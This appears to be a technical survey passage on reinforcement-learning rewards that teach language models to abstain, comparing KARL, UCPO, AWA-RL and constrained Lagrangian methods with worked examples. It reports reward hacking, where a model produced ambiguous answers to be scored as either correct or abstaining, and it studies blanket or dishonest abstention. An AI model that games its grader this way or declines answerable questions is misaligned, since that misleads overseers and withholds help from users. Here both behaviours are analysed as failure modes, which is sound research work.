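*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) trains models both to spot contradictory problems and to admit when a solvable problem is too hard for them. The reward for admitting this is proportional to τ − β, where β is the share of the group's responses that are correct and τ is raised steadily during training. A correct answer earns 1 and an error 0. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the group is large, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the model's chance of being correct exceeds τ/(1 + a), where a is the share of responses that attempt an answer. With τ at 0.6, this threshold is 0.3 for a model that always answers and approaches 0.6 for one that nearly always abstains. The threshold rises because β counts abstentions as failures, so abstaining more lowers β and increases the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* divides correct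 answers by attempts alone, so its estimate of the model's ability becomes noisier as abstention rises but does not drift.

*KARL* uses a cruder signal, whether any of eight responses is correct. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. This is meant to teach the model to abstain only on questions beyond its knowledge.

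This rule also makes the threshold depend on how often the model currently abstains. An abstention earns 1 only if none of the other seven responses is correct, which has probability (1 − aq)⁷. Leaving normalisation aside, answering earns more on average when q exceeds this probability. The threshold is about 0.20 for a model that always answers and about 0.63 for one that answers a tenth of the time. A question with q = 0.5 could therefore go from worth answering to worth declining without any change in the model's accuracy on it.

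The rule by itself also does not reduce the effect of groups containing only errors and abstentions, to which *KARL* attributes early collapse. Such a group has just two reward values, and after normalisation the advantages are the same whether those values are 1 and −1 or 0 and −1. The researchers handle these groups with a two-stage schedule. In the first half of training, half of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, under which a group of errors and abstentions has no effect. The other questions use the new reward, which applies to all questions in the second half of training.

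| Training, tested on NaturalQuestions | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |
| *KARL*, both stages | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% |

Compared with the fixed reward, the new method gave Llama 7.8 points more correct answers and 5.2 points more errors. This is a net gain if an error does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Qwen gained 14.4 points of correct answers and 19.1 points of errors, so if each error cancels out one correct answer, the fixed reward would score higher, by 6.8 to 2.1. The new method ranks first for both models on the paper's own reliability score, which weights the outcomes differently.

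The schedule can produce too much or too little abstention, as the researchers showed with Llama. Without the first stage, the model ended with 50.0% abstentions and 36.0% correct answers. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore abstention because the model sampled no abstentions to reinforce. Training on questions that the model already got right about 90% of the time left it with 0.5% abstentions and 51.0% errors. Using groups of four sampled responses, which more often contain no correct answer even when the model could give one, raised abstention to 56.8%.

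*KARL* also reports reward hacking. When a language model judged all three outcomes, training encouraged ambiguous responses that could count as correct if they contained the right answer and as abstentions if they did not. *KARL* now identifies abstentions by matching set phrases and sends only the remaining responses to the judge.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same any-correct rule to groups of 16 and adds a reward for self-assessment. Before its final answer, the model writes a verdict on its own draft, and it earns extra reward if the verdict is correct. On grade-school mathematics problems, the self-assessment reward alone reduced the share of wrong drafts that Qwen2.5 7B endorsed from 28% to 19%, but the model still answered every question. The any-correct rule alone lowered coverage to 93.5% and raised the accuracy of the answers given from 84.8% to 90.2%.

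### Separate advantages for answers and abstentions

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, normalise right and wrong answers only against each other. They then give each abstention the advantage of a correct answer multiplied by a gain. If R, W and U are the shares of right, wrong and abstaining responses in the group,

gain = [W/(U + W)] × (1 − U) − w × [R/(R + W)] × U,

where the weight w is 1 by default. The first term is large when the model makes many errors and seldom abstains. The second grows as the model abstains on questions it can answer. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for a given accuracy on attempted answers, the gain falls steadily as abstention rises and crosses zero exactly once. More abstention therefore weakens the incentive to abstain and eventually reverses it.

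Suppose training could set the abstention rate separately for each question, using large groups and w = 1. On a question that the model gets right in 90% of its attempts, the rate would settle at 22%, where the rule's push vanishes. It would settle at 44% for 50% accuracy and at 72% for 10% accuracy. (The paper reports a gain of zero when the three outcomes are equally common, but its formula gives 1/6.) With a threshold of 0.5, an ideal policy would always answer at 90% accuracy and never at 10%. The rule resists blanket abstention by settling on a mixture, in which the model withholds some answers that are very likely right and gives others that are very likely wrong.

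The researchers also discard any group that doesn't contain at least one right and one wrong answer. This removes the groups of errors and abstentions that can start a collapse, but also the questions on which every sampled attempt fails, where abstaining is most clearly honest.

With Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, fixed abention rewards of 0.5 or more (on a scale from 0 for an error to 1 for a correct answer) drove abstention to 100% during training. The new method abstained on 39% of test questions and got 28.5% of its answers right, against 24.9% for the best fixed reward. With Qwen3 8B, which is much stronger at mathematics, the new method got 79.6% of its answers right, against 77.7%. Without the adjustable gain, Llama's abstention rose to about 80%. The paper also says that mathematics training collapsed late without the filter, but its test scores for that variant are close to those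 of the full method.

To check whether their Qwen3 8B model abstained honestly, Zeng and colleagues gave the questions it had declined to a version trained without an abstention reward. That version got 46% of them right, compared with 73% of all the questions. The declined questions were therefore harder than average, but a similar model could still get nearly half of them right, though partly by guessing, since they were multiple-choice.

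In a group as small as eight responses, the gain can range only from −0.354 to 0.732, and one unusual response changes it a lot. The researchers therefore average each question's gain with the mean gain of the whole batch, which reduces noise but loses some detail about individual questions, and then stretch the result towards ±1.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues retested the method with groups of five, otherwise keeping the rule's original settings. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, coverage ranged from 15% to 74%. Qwen3 8B answered 17% of NaturalQuestions but 41% of PopQA, where 72% of its answers were wrong. Mean selective risk over the nine combinations was 32.0%, compared with 22.6% at the same coverage for models trained only for accuracy when a separate confidence estimator withheld their lowest-scoring answers. The filter may be partly responsible. On a hard question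 set, many groups of five contain no correct answer, so the filter prevents the questions that most need abstention from influencing training.

### A difficulty estimate made before training

The rules so far all estimate ability from the policy that they are changing. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, measure it once, before abstention training starts. Their method, AWA-RL, trains search agents, models that look up evidence over several turns before answering. A version of the agent with no abstention training first attempts every practice question. Its success rate p, with a floor of 0.05, sets the base reward for abstaining:

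base reward = 1 − pᵍ,

where g is a "courage" exponent between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 and an error 0. If p still describes the model's ability, the answering threshold is 0.5 at g = 1 and about 0.25 at g = 0.2, the setting that worked best.

The average base reward in a batch also serves as the expected abstention rate. If the model abstains more often than that, the rewards for abstaining move towards −1 in proportion to the excess, and if it abstains less often, they move towards 1. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to having a target rate, but the rate is determined by p and g rather than by how many errors the designer will tolerate.

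The expected abstention rate can also differ from the rate of the ideal policy at the corresponding threshold. For the five groups of questions in the earlier example, with correctness probabilities from 0.95 to 0.10, the expected rate is 43% at g = 1, compared with 40% for the ideal policy, and 14% at g = 0.2, compared with 20%. The correction depends only on the recent gap between the actual and expected rates. It does not accumulate while a gap persists, as a learned multiplier would, so the actual rate can settle at a different value from the expected rate.

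Without prior search training, the model abstained on 99.9% of questions under a fixed abstention reward of 0.05, although answering was worthwhile whenever its chance of being right exceeded 5%. With AWA-RL at g = 0.2, it abstained on 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% of all questions correctly. AWA-RL's advantage was smaller when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful searches. A fixed reward of 0.2 then gave 23.9% abstention and 48.8% correct answers, while AWA-RL at g = 0.25 gave 22.5% and 50.9%.

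After that fine-tuning, the exponent g controlled abstention reasonably well, with the rate falling steadily from 38.3% at g = 1 to 12.5% at g = 0.125. Without the fine-tuning, abstention rose from 36.0% to 39.5% as g fell from 1 to 0.5, then fell at lower values. The researchers acknowledge that finding the best value still takes trial and error for each dataset and starting model.

Measuring ability in advance prevents new abstentions from distorting the estimate, but the estimate can go out of date, as Wei and colleagues' list of unknown questions did. AWA-RL reduces this risk by measuring a model that has already had ordinary training for accuracy, though abstention training may still change what the agent can find.

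### Measured and inferred instability

Most of the measured failures come from fixed rewards or from incomplete versions of these methods, such as *KARL* with a purely right-or-wrong first stage or UCPO without its adjustable gain. The complete methods looked steadier in their designers' tests. The abstention rate under AWA-RL levelled off within the first 20 to 30 of 90 training steps, and three runs of UCPO with different random seeds got between 57.6% and 59.0% of their answers right on general questions. The wide range of coverage in the outside retest shows that its abstention rate is hard to predict, a separate problem from instability within a run.

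The feedback loops, in which abstention makes a question look harder and so encourages more abstention, are inferred from the reward formulas. They would push the model towards always abstaining, but the full *KARL* runs ended at 41% and 50% abstention on NaturalQuestions, so something else in training must have offset them. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also infer the need for smoothing in AWA-RL. They reason that random changes in the abstention rate between batches would make the reward fluctuate, so they average the excess over time and round it to steps of 0.1.

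Zhang, Wang and colleagues infer from the work of Che and colleagues that adjustable advantages cannot fully fix blanket abstention. The methods' rules give this some support. When every response in a group is an abstention, *TIAR* makes no correction and UCPO discards the group. Such a group also has no effect under *KARL* and AWA-RL, as under a fixed reward. These methods therefore have to prevent blanket abstention, because their rewards cannot reverse it once it is complete.

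### Credit by question, without a target

The strongest argument for reweighting is that it can set the reward separately for each question. A single multiplier changes the penalty for errors on every question at once, whereas a per-question rule can encourage abstention where the model keeps failing and discourage it where the model succeeds. That could help with the failure Che and colleagues found, in which a model learned to abstain on easy questions from the reward it received on hard ones. However, the model would use the same parameters for both, so training on hard questions could still affect its decisions on easy ones.

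However, these methods don't let a designer set the final rates directly. Each method replaces the fixed reward with other settings to tune: a strength for *TIAR*, a data mixture and a switching time for *KARL*, a weight for UCPO and an exponent for AWA-RL. None of these settings specifies an error rate. With the same *KARL* recipe, Llama answered 16.7% of NaturalQuestions wrongly and Qwen 24.2%. A designer who could accept errors on at most 10% of questions would have to change the settings and retrain until the measured rate was low enough.

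## Abstention as a constrained optimisation problem

A designer who can accept errors on at most 8% of questions can set that limit as a training constraint and have the reward determined during training. The model is then trained to answer as many questions correctly as possible while keeping its error rate at or below ε, the constraint target.

### From a cap to a reward

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward to maximise. A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions, one of which is the objective while the others restrict which policies are acceptable, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. For a model that answers one question at a time, the state is the question, the action is the whole response,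 and the process ends there.

The limit has to apply to something measurable. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to a response that breaks a rule and 0 to any other response. The average cost is then the share of responses that break the rule, so a designer can set the limit as a percentage. If the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the error rate.

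Let C be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and W the error rate. The usual method combines the objective and the cap in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = C − λ(W − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multiplier λ to lower it. If W is above ε, raising λ lowers L without limit, so a policy that exceeds the cap cannot be the solution. If W is at or below ε, the lowest possible value of L is C. The solution is therefore the policy with the most correct answers among those within the cap.

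C and W are both averages over responses, so L splits into a contribution from each response. A correct answer contributes 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. The remaining term, λε, doesn't depend on the responses, so it doesn't affect the best policy. Chow's rule followed from these same rewards, with the answering threshold at λ/(1 + λ). The multiplier λ is therefore the error penalty, and its value is determined during training once the designer sets the cap ε.

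### Solving the example for a cap of 8%

The example population has five equal groups of questions, with correctness probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. If wrong answers are capped at 8% of all questions, the model should start with the groups that yield the most correct answers per error. Answering the 0.95 group uses 1 percentage point of the cap and the 0.80 group uses 4, which leaves 3. Answering the whole 0.60 group would use 8, so the model can answer three eighths of it. It is then correct on 19 + 16 + 4.5 = 39.5% of all questions, wrong on 8%, and abstains on 52.5%.

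The ideal policy answers part of a group only if answering and abstaining earn the same reward there. The threshold must therefore be exactly 0.60, which makes λ = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A lower penalty would make the policy answer the whole group and exceed the cap, while a higher one would make it abstain on the whole group and leave 3 points of the allowance unused.

At any cap, the multiplier also measures how many more correct answers a slightly looser cap would allow. Near a cap of 8%, each extra percentage point of permitted error allows 1.5 more points of correct answers.

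| Error cap | Group answered in part | λ | Correct at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 0.95 | 19 | 19% |
| 1–5% | 0.80 | 4 | 35% |
| 5–13% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 47% |
| 13–25% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 55% |
| 25–43% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 57% |
| Above 43% | none | 0 | 57% |

Where two ranges of the cap meet, λ can take any value between the values for those ranges. For example, at a cap of exactly 5%, λ can be anything from 1.5 to 4.

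### One penalty, many error rates

All caps between 5% and 13% have the same multiplier, λ = 1.5, so setting the penalty to 1.5 is not enough to obtain an error rate of 8%. With this penalty, a policy that declines the whole 0.60 group earns 0.35 − 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.275 points per question. The constrained solution earns 0.395 − 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.275, and answering the whole group earns 0.47 − 1.5 × 0.13 = 0.275. Because these rewards are equal, the reward alone does not favour any of the three policies.

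This is a general feature of constrained problems. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the constrained optimum is always among the policies that maximise the reward at the best multiplier, but that other policies in that set may break the constraints. In the paper's example, an agent moves among three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them. At the best multipliers, every policy earns the same reward, including those that ignore both requirements.

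*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only random play remains safe if the opponent can adapt. Similarly, answering part of the group is stable only because λ can change in response. If the model answers the whole group, the error rate rises to 13% and λ increases.

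Exact ties like this one depend on many questions sharing one value of q. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's fixed penalty for rejecting with two constrained versions, a cap on selective risk and a minimum coverage. All three lead to a threshold, with some probability of answering cases that fall exactly on it. A constraint's target determines that probability, whereas a fixed penalty leaves it arbitrary. When q varies continuously, almost no cases fall on the threshold, so that probability no longer matters. A fixed penalty would therefore usually imply one error rate for the ideal policy on a real question set.

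That rate can still be extremely sensitive to the penalty. A KL anchor breaks the tie by pulling the model towards its starting answering rate when the rewards are equal. Suppose each group has its own gate, the model starts by answering 88% of the time, and the anchor's strength is 0.001. The gate equation of Che and colleagues then gives an answering rate for the 0.60 group of 99% at λ = 1.494 and 1% at λ = 1.517. A designer setting λ by hand would need a value near 1.506 to get the desired 37.5%. A learned multiplier can find that value, though it may also swing back and forth across it.

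Answering only part of a group also has a practical drawback. If the model chooses at random which questions to answer, one person may get an answer and another a refusal to the same question. The blog post warns that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomised policies, because they raise questions of accountability and reproducibility.

### A better model can need a larger penalty

Suppose further training raises the third group's correctness probability from 0.60 to 0.80. With λ still at 1.5, the ideal policy answers every question in the first three groups. It is correct on 51% of all questions and wrong on 9%, which is over the cap.

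To bring wrong answers back to 8% of questions, the model has to answer the 0.95 group and seven eighths of the two groups at 0.80. It is then correct on 47% of questions, and the multiplier is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The penalty has to rise from 1.5 to 4 even though the model has improved, because the answers it now has to withhold are more likely to be correct, and discouraging them takes a larger penalty.

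Much smaller improvements also matter. If the third group rose only to 0.61, the ideal policy under a fixed penalty of 1.5 would answer all of it, and the error rate would be 12.8%. Reinforcement learning often improves accuracy while it teaches abstention, so the right penalty can change during training.

Whether the cap should be enforced after such an improvement is debatable. Enforcing it removes 1 point of errors and 4 points of correct answers. If an error does 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the fixed-penalty policy is better, with a net benefit of 37.5 points per hundred questions compared with 35 for the capped policy. A cap makes more sense when the 8% limit is itself a requirement, or when nobody can quantify the harm.

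### When the multiplier is zero

The solution of a constrained problem satisfies complementary slackness, λ × (W − ε) = 0, so either the error rate W equals the cap ε or the multiplier λ is zero. With a cap of 50%, the example model can answer every question and be wrong on 43% of them, so the cap has no effect and λ is zero. With a cap of 8%, λ is positive and the error rate is exactly 8%.

The ideal policy's error rate reaches the cap whenever raising the cap would allow more correct answers. A designer who would prefer an error rate of 6% therefore has to set the cap at 6%, because the optimal policy under an 8% cap will not stay below 8%.

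### Strong duality and strict feasibility

Learning λ helps little unless some value of λ leads to the constrained optimum. The dual function gives the highest value that L can reach at each λ. It is never lower than the constrained optimum, because any policy that meets the cap has L ≥ C. In the example with a cap of 8%, its values are as follows.

| λ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
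| Highest value of L | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.395 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The minimum is 0.395, the same as the share of correct answers in the constrained solution. This equality is called strong duality, and any difference between the two values is a duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin, a condition called strict feasibility or Slater's condition.

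The proof relies on mixing two policies, which mixes their error and correct-answer rates in the same proportions. A policy that answers the first two groups has 5% errors and 35% correct answers, and one that answers the first three has 13% and 47%. Using the first policy five eighths of the time and the second the rest of the time gives 8% errors and 39.5% correct answers, which is the constrained optimum. If the model had to answer each group completely or not at all, it could reach at most 35% correct answers under the cap, and the gap would be 4.5 points.

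Researchers often have to assume strict feasibility. *ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025), for instance, trains models to write database queries while requiring at least 95% of responses to satisfy each of several rules, and it assumes that some setting of the model's weights can do better than every limit. An error cap requires no such assumption, because a model that always abstains has an error rate of zero, which is below any positive ε.

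An error cap does not prevent blanket abstention, because only the objective, the count of correct answers, favours answering. If training collapses in the way Che and colleagues found, the error rate will be well under the cap. The multiplier will then fall, which strengthens the incentive to answer, but this helps only if the model still samples some answers for training to reinforce.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the problem has the convex structure the theorem requires over the set of all possible policies, but loses it once the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights. For abstention, the set of all possible policies is too broad, because it includes one that answers every question correctly and never needs to abstain. The example avoids this by holding each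 q fixed and letting the policy choose only whether to answer. That restricted problem is a linear program, so strong duality holds for it too. Training a network doesn't exactly match either the unrestricted problem or the restricted one, and may have a duality gap.

The duality gap can also be positive without neural networks. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small problem with a positive gap, in which the policy has to cope with the worst of several possible rules for how actions lead to new states. Answering a single question does not lead to new states. Even a cap that must hold on several different mixes of questions is equivalent to several linear caps, so it creates no gap in the restricted problem.

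### Which rate to constrain

A designer could limit quantities other than the error rate, and each choice produces a different learned reward. In the table, r and μ are multipliers, and the last row changes the objective to minimising errors.

| Constraint | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at most ε | 1 | −λ | 0 | λ/(1 + λ) |
| Selective risk at most ε | 1 + λε | −λ(1 − ε) | 0 | λ(1 − ε)/(1 + λ) |
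| Abstention rate at least α | 1 | 0 | r | r |
| Missed answers at most δ | 0 | −1 | −μq on average | 1/(1 + μ) |

Capping **selective risk**, the share of answers that are wrong, at ε means requiring W ≤ ε × coverage. Each answer raises this limit on W, so a correct one scores more than 1. In the original example, a cap of 15% lets the model answer the first two groups and 20% of the third, giving 44% coverage and a 6.6% error rate. The threshold has to be 0.60, so 0.85λ/(1 + λ) = 0.6 and λ = 2.4. Although this λ is higher than the earlier 1.5, a correct answer now scores 1.36 and a wrong one −2.04, so the ratio of penalty to reward is still 1.5.

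This threshold stays below 1 − ε however large λ becomes. With a 15% cap on selective risk, the ideal policy therefore never withholds an answer that is at least 85% likely to be right, which an error cap cannot guarantee. The two caps also affect the improved model differently. When the third group's accuracy rises to 0.80, answering the first three groups gives a selective risk of exactly 15%, so the model can answer them all. However, total errors can grow with coverage, and here they rise from 6.6% to 9% of questions.

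Blanket abstention meets a selective-risk cap only with equality, because both sides of the inequality are zero. Strict feasibility therefore requires some answers with q above 1 − ε. In the example, every policy that answers anything has a selective risk of at least 5%, so blanket abstention would be the only acceptable policy under a 4% cap.

A cap on average selective risk lets safe answers make up for risky ones. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) instead limits the error rate on each question separately, measured over repeated responses to that question. With a limit of 15% on every question, the example model could answer only the 0.95 group. Coverage is 24 points lower than under the average cap, but no answered question has more than a 15% risk of error.

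**Abstention rate.** If the designer requires the model to abstain on at least a share α of questions, the multiplier is an abstention bonus. A minimum of 52.5% gives the same policy as the 8% error cap in the original example, with a learned bonus of 0.6. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* uses hand-chosen bonuses instead. A minimum abstention rate does not cap the error rate. With the same 52.5% minimum, the ideal policy makes errors on 6.5% of questions if the third group improves to 0.80, and on 15% if a second 0.60 group replaces the easiest group.

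A maximum abstention rate is sometimes more useful. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends one when the bottleneck is how fast someone, such as a team of reviewers, can process the declined cases. It credits Chow with deriving the best rule for both a fixed penalty for each abstention and a bounded rate in 1957. A maximum directly prevents the model from abstaining on every question, but once the model reaches it, the model must answer even if every remaining question is hard.

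If responses include a stated confidence, the designer can limit only the wrong answers given with high confidence. A model can meet this limit by never being confident, much as it can meet a cap on errors by always abstaining. *Deliberative Searcher* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum for a broader measure called reliability, which is the share of responses that are either right and confident or wrong and unconfident.

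Reliability alone doesn't show how often a model is unconfident when it is right. On HotpotQA, their 7B model was right 62% of the time, had a reliability of 65%, and gave confident wrong answers to 5% of questions. These figures imply that it was unconfident in nearly half of its correct answers, or about 30% of all its responses. On GAIA, a hard benchmark where the model was right 15% of the time, its reliability was 89%, but it could have reached 85% by never expressing confidence.

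**Missed answers.** The designer can also limit the share of questions on which the model withholds an answer that would have been right. In the example, the model gets 57% of questions right if it answers everything and at most 39.5% under the 8% error cap, so it misses 17.5%. Minimising errors with missed answers capped at 17.5% gives the same policy, with μ = 2/3, the reciprocal of 1.5. This is the only constraint in the table that directly limits dishonest abstention, and blanket abstention violates it by missing all 57%. It does not cap the error rate. To measure missed answers, the trainer has to find out what the model would have said, for example by forcing an answer on questions it declined, as Che and colleagues did in their tests.

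A designer could cap both errors and missed answers to limit guessing and refusal, but the two caps may be incompatible. In the example, keeping missed answers to 10% requires 47% correct answers, which comes with 13% errors. No policy can also meet an 8% error cap, so the multipliers would keep growing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, an essay arguing for constraints in deep learning, suggest treating a multiplier that keeps growing as a useful sign that its constraint cannot be met.

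### Is a constraint just a penalty?

A sceptic could say that the constrained method trains on rewards of 1, −λ and 0, exactly as a fixed penalty does, and that calling λ a multiplier adds nothing. This is mostly correct for the optimum itself. Paternain and colleagues conclude from strong duality that varying the weights gives the same set of best trade-offs as varying the constraint targets. Ramirez and colleagues accept that, for convex problems, the constrained solution is among the optima of the penalised problem when the penalty equals the right multiplier. They also describe a fixed penalty as a special case of the Lagrangian method, with the multiplier's step size set to zero.

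The equivalence requires knowing the right multiplier in advance. In the example, finding 1.5 required knowing every group's q, which a designer doesn't know. Mohamadi and colleagues recommend choosing λ empirically, using the wrong-answer and abstention rates on a development set. A designer who does this has to retrain after each adjustment, whereas constrained optimisation adjusts the multiplier within a single run.

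Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a network in which at least half the weights had to be zero. Searching for a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. In another test, a small classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the penalties brought the average within a percentage point of 70%, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did.

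This test somewhat favours the constrained method, because a step size only has to be roughly right and the authors concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. It still supports their claim that a step size is easier to choose than a penalty. Neither experiment involved a language model or abstention, so the reduction in tuning effort could be larger or smaller for abstention training.

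A fixed penalty is not always equivalent to the constraint, even at the right value of λ. The tie at λ = 1.5 is one exception. A more serious exception arises when the set of achievable trade-offs is not convex, because there may then be no fixed penalty that gives the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues give a one-variable example in which the solution violates the constraint for any penalty below 1 and satisfies it far more strictly than necessary for any penalty above 1. More generally, *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a class of problems that includes constrained ones cannot be expressed through a reward that stays the same over time, whereas the Lagrangian reward changes whenever λ does.

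The difference is clearest when the model improves or the questions become harder between training runs. A fixed λ then keeps the same rate of exchange between errors and correct answers, while a fixed ε keeps the same error rate. If a second 0.60 group replaces the easiest group in the example, the multiplier stays at 1.5, but the error rate at that penalty could now be anything from 4% to 20%. An 8% cap instead gives a single outcome, with 22% correct answers and 30% coverage. Ramirez and colleagues argue that targets transfer between models and tasks more easily than penalties do, because a target is stated in the units of the thing it limits.

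Changing the target is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model trained with one fixed penalty generally needs retraining, or replacing, when errors become more or less serious. A model trained to a cap of 8% has the same limitation if the designer later wants 3%, because the multiplier is used only during training and can't be adjusted in the finished model.

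A stated target also lets other people see when a requirement has been relaxed. Raising an error cap from 8% to 13% does this openly, whereas lowering a penalty from 2 to 1.5 looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give this accountability as a main reason to prefer constraints, though they accept that a penalty is more natural for a preference with no clear threshold. They also accept that the Lagrangian method can oscillate or diverge in deep learning, where each multiplier update uses an error rate estimated from a small batch of responses.

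## Updating the multiplier: stability and oscillation

Training has to adjust the multiplier while the model is still changing, using error rates measured on small batches. A typical training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of questions and sample several responses to each.
2. Grade the responses and compute Ŵ, the share that are wrong.
3. Raise λ if Ŵ is above the cap ε, and lower it if Ŵ is below.
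4. Score each response with 1 for correct, −λ for wrong and 0 for an abstention, compute the advantages, and update the policy.

Some programs update the policy first and the multiplier λ afterwards. Whatever the order, λ responds to the policy's errors and the policy responds to λ, each with a delay, and these delays can make both oscillate around their targets.

### Two update rules

The most common rule is projected gradient descent:

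λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ŵ − ε)),

where η is the step size and the maximum keeps λ from going negative. In the example with a cap of 8%, a model that answers everything is wrong on 43% of questions, so at η = 0.1 the multiplier rises by 0.035 per update. The rise slows as errors fall. If the policy always kept up with the ideal one, λ would take about 200 updates to get from 0 to 1.5. It would spend more than 160 of them between 0.67 and 1.5, where the error rate is 13% and the violation only 5 points.

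A multiplicative rule takes the same step on the logarithm of λ:

λ ← λ × exp(η(Ŵ − ε)).

Li and colleagues use this multiplicative rule because it keeps λ positive and improves numerical stability, but λ grows slowly when it starts small. Suppose λ starts at 0.01, the step size is 0.1, and the model falls short of the constraint by 0.3 at every update. Each update then multiplies λ by about 1.03, so λ takes ln(100)/0.03, or about 153 updates, to reach 1. The additive rule would take 33. In a run of 300 steps, the multiplicative rule would keep λ below 1 for about half the training.

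The choice of optimiser can also change the update rule. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) points out that when Adam updates the multiplier, the size of the first step depends only on η, because Adam rescales the gradient. A 1-point violation therefore moves λ as far on that step as a 35-point violation. Later steps depend on Adam's running averages of past violations.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

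λ keeps rising while the error rate is above the cap. Because the policy takes time to respond, λ can rise past the value that would eventually bring errors down to the cap. When the error rate reaches the cap, λ is too high, so errors continue to fall, and λ starts to decrease only once they are below the cap.

A linear model shows when this produces oscillation. Let the error rate W move towards an equilibrium at speed k, let that equilibrium fall by b for each unit of λ, and let λ accumulate the violation at speed η. If λ* is the multiplier at which the equilibrium equals the cap, then

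dW/dt = −k[(W − ε) + b(λ − λ*)] and dλ/dt = η(W − ε).

Writing x for the violation W − ε and combining the two equations gives

x″ + kx′ + kbηx = 0,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction k. It oscillates when k² < 4kbη, that is, when ηb exceeds k/4.

Suppose the policy closes 5% of the gap to its equilibrium at each update (k = 0.05) and each unit of λ reduces error by 20 percentage points (b = 0.2). Oscillation then begins at η = 0.0625. This value of b is close to the average in the example population, where error falls by about 23 points per unit between λ = 0 and λ = 1.5.

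| Step size η | Updates per cycle | Each swing compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no oscillation | – |
| 0.1 | 324 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 129 | 20% |
| 1 | 65 | 44% |

At η = 0.1 the oscillation is too small to notice. At η = 1, an error rate that peaks 10 points above the cap then falls to 4.4 points below it, rises to 2 points above it, and so on.

A designer could avoid oscillation by updating the multiplier much more slowly than the policy. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that convergence proofs for the standard method usually assume this. They add that a slow multiplier may let the policy break the constraint for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

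### Switching between 5% and 13%

In the example population, the error rate falls in steps as λ rises, rather than smoothly as the linear model assumes. When λ passes 1.5, the ideal policy stops answering the 0.60 group and its error rate drops from 13% to 5%, skipping the 8% target.

If a is the share of the 0.60 group that the model answers, and it already makes the right decision on the other groups, the Lagrangian becomes

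L = 0.395 + 0.08(1.5 − λ)(a − 0.375).

The policy is trained to increase L, while the multiplier is updated to decrease it. When λ is below 1.5, training raises a. Once a exceeds 0.375, errors exceed the cap and λ rises. Once λ exceeds 1.5, training lowers a, and λ falls after a drops below 0.375. The two values therefore oscillate around the solution, and nothing in the updates damps the oscillation.

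Li and colleagues show that when the objective is a product of the two players' variables, as it is here, ordinary gradient steps taken by both players at the same time move them further from the solution with each step. If λ is updated first and the policy then responds to the new value, as in the loop above, they no longer drift outward but still circle the solution. If the swings are large enough, a reaches its limits of 0 and 1, and the error rate switches between 5% and 13%.

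Over a long run, phases at 13% and 5% can still average 8%. But a developer usually deploys the last model, which is at either 13% or 5%. Convergence of the average is therefore a much weaker guarantee than last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the solution. Choosing a saved model from the 5% phase would satisfy the cap, but that model answers 35% of questions correctly, 4.5 points fewer than the constrained optimum.

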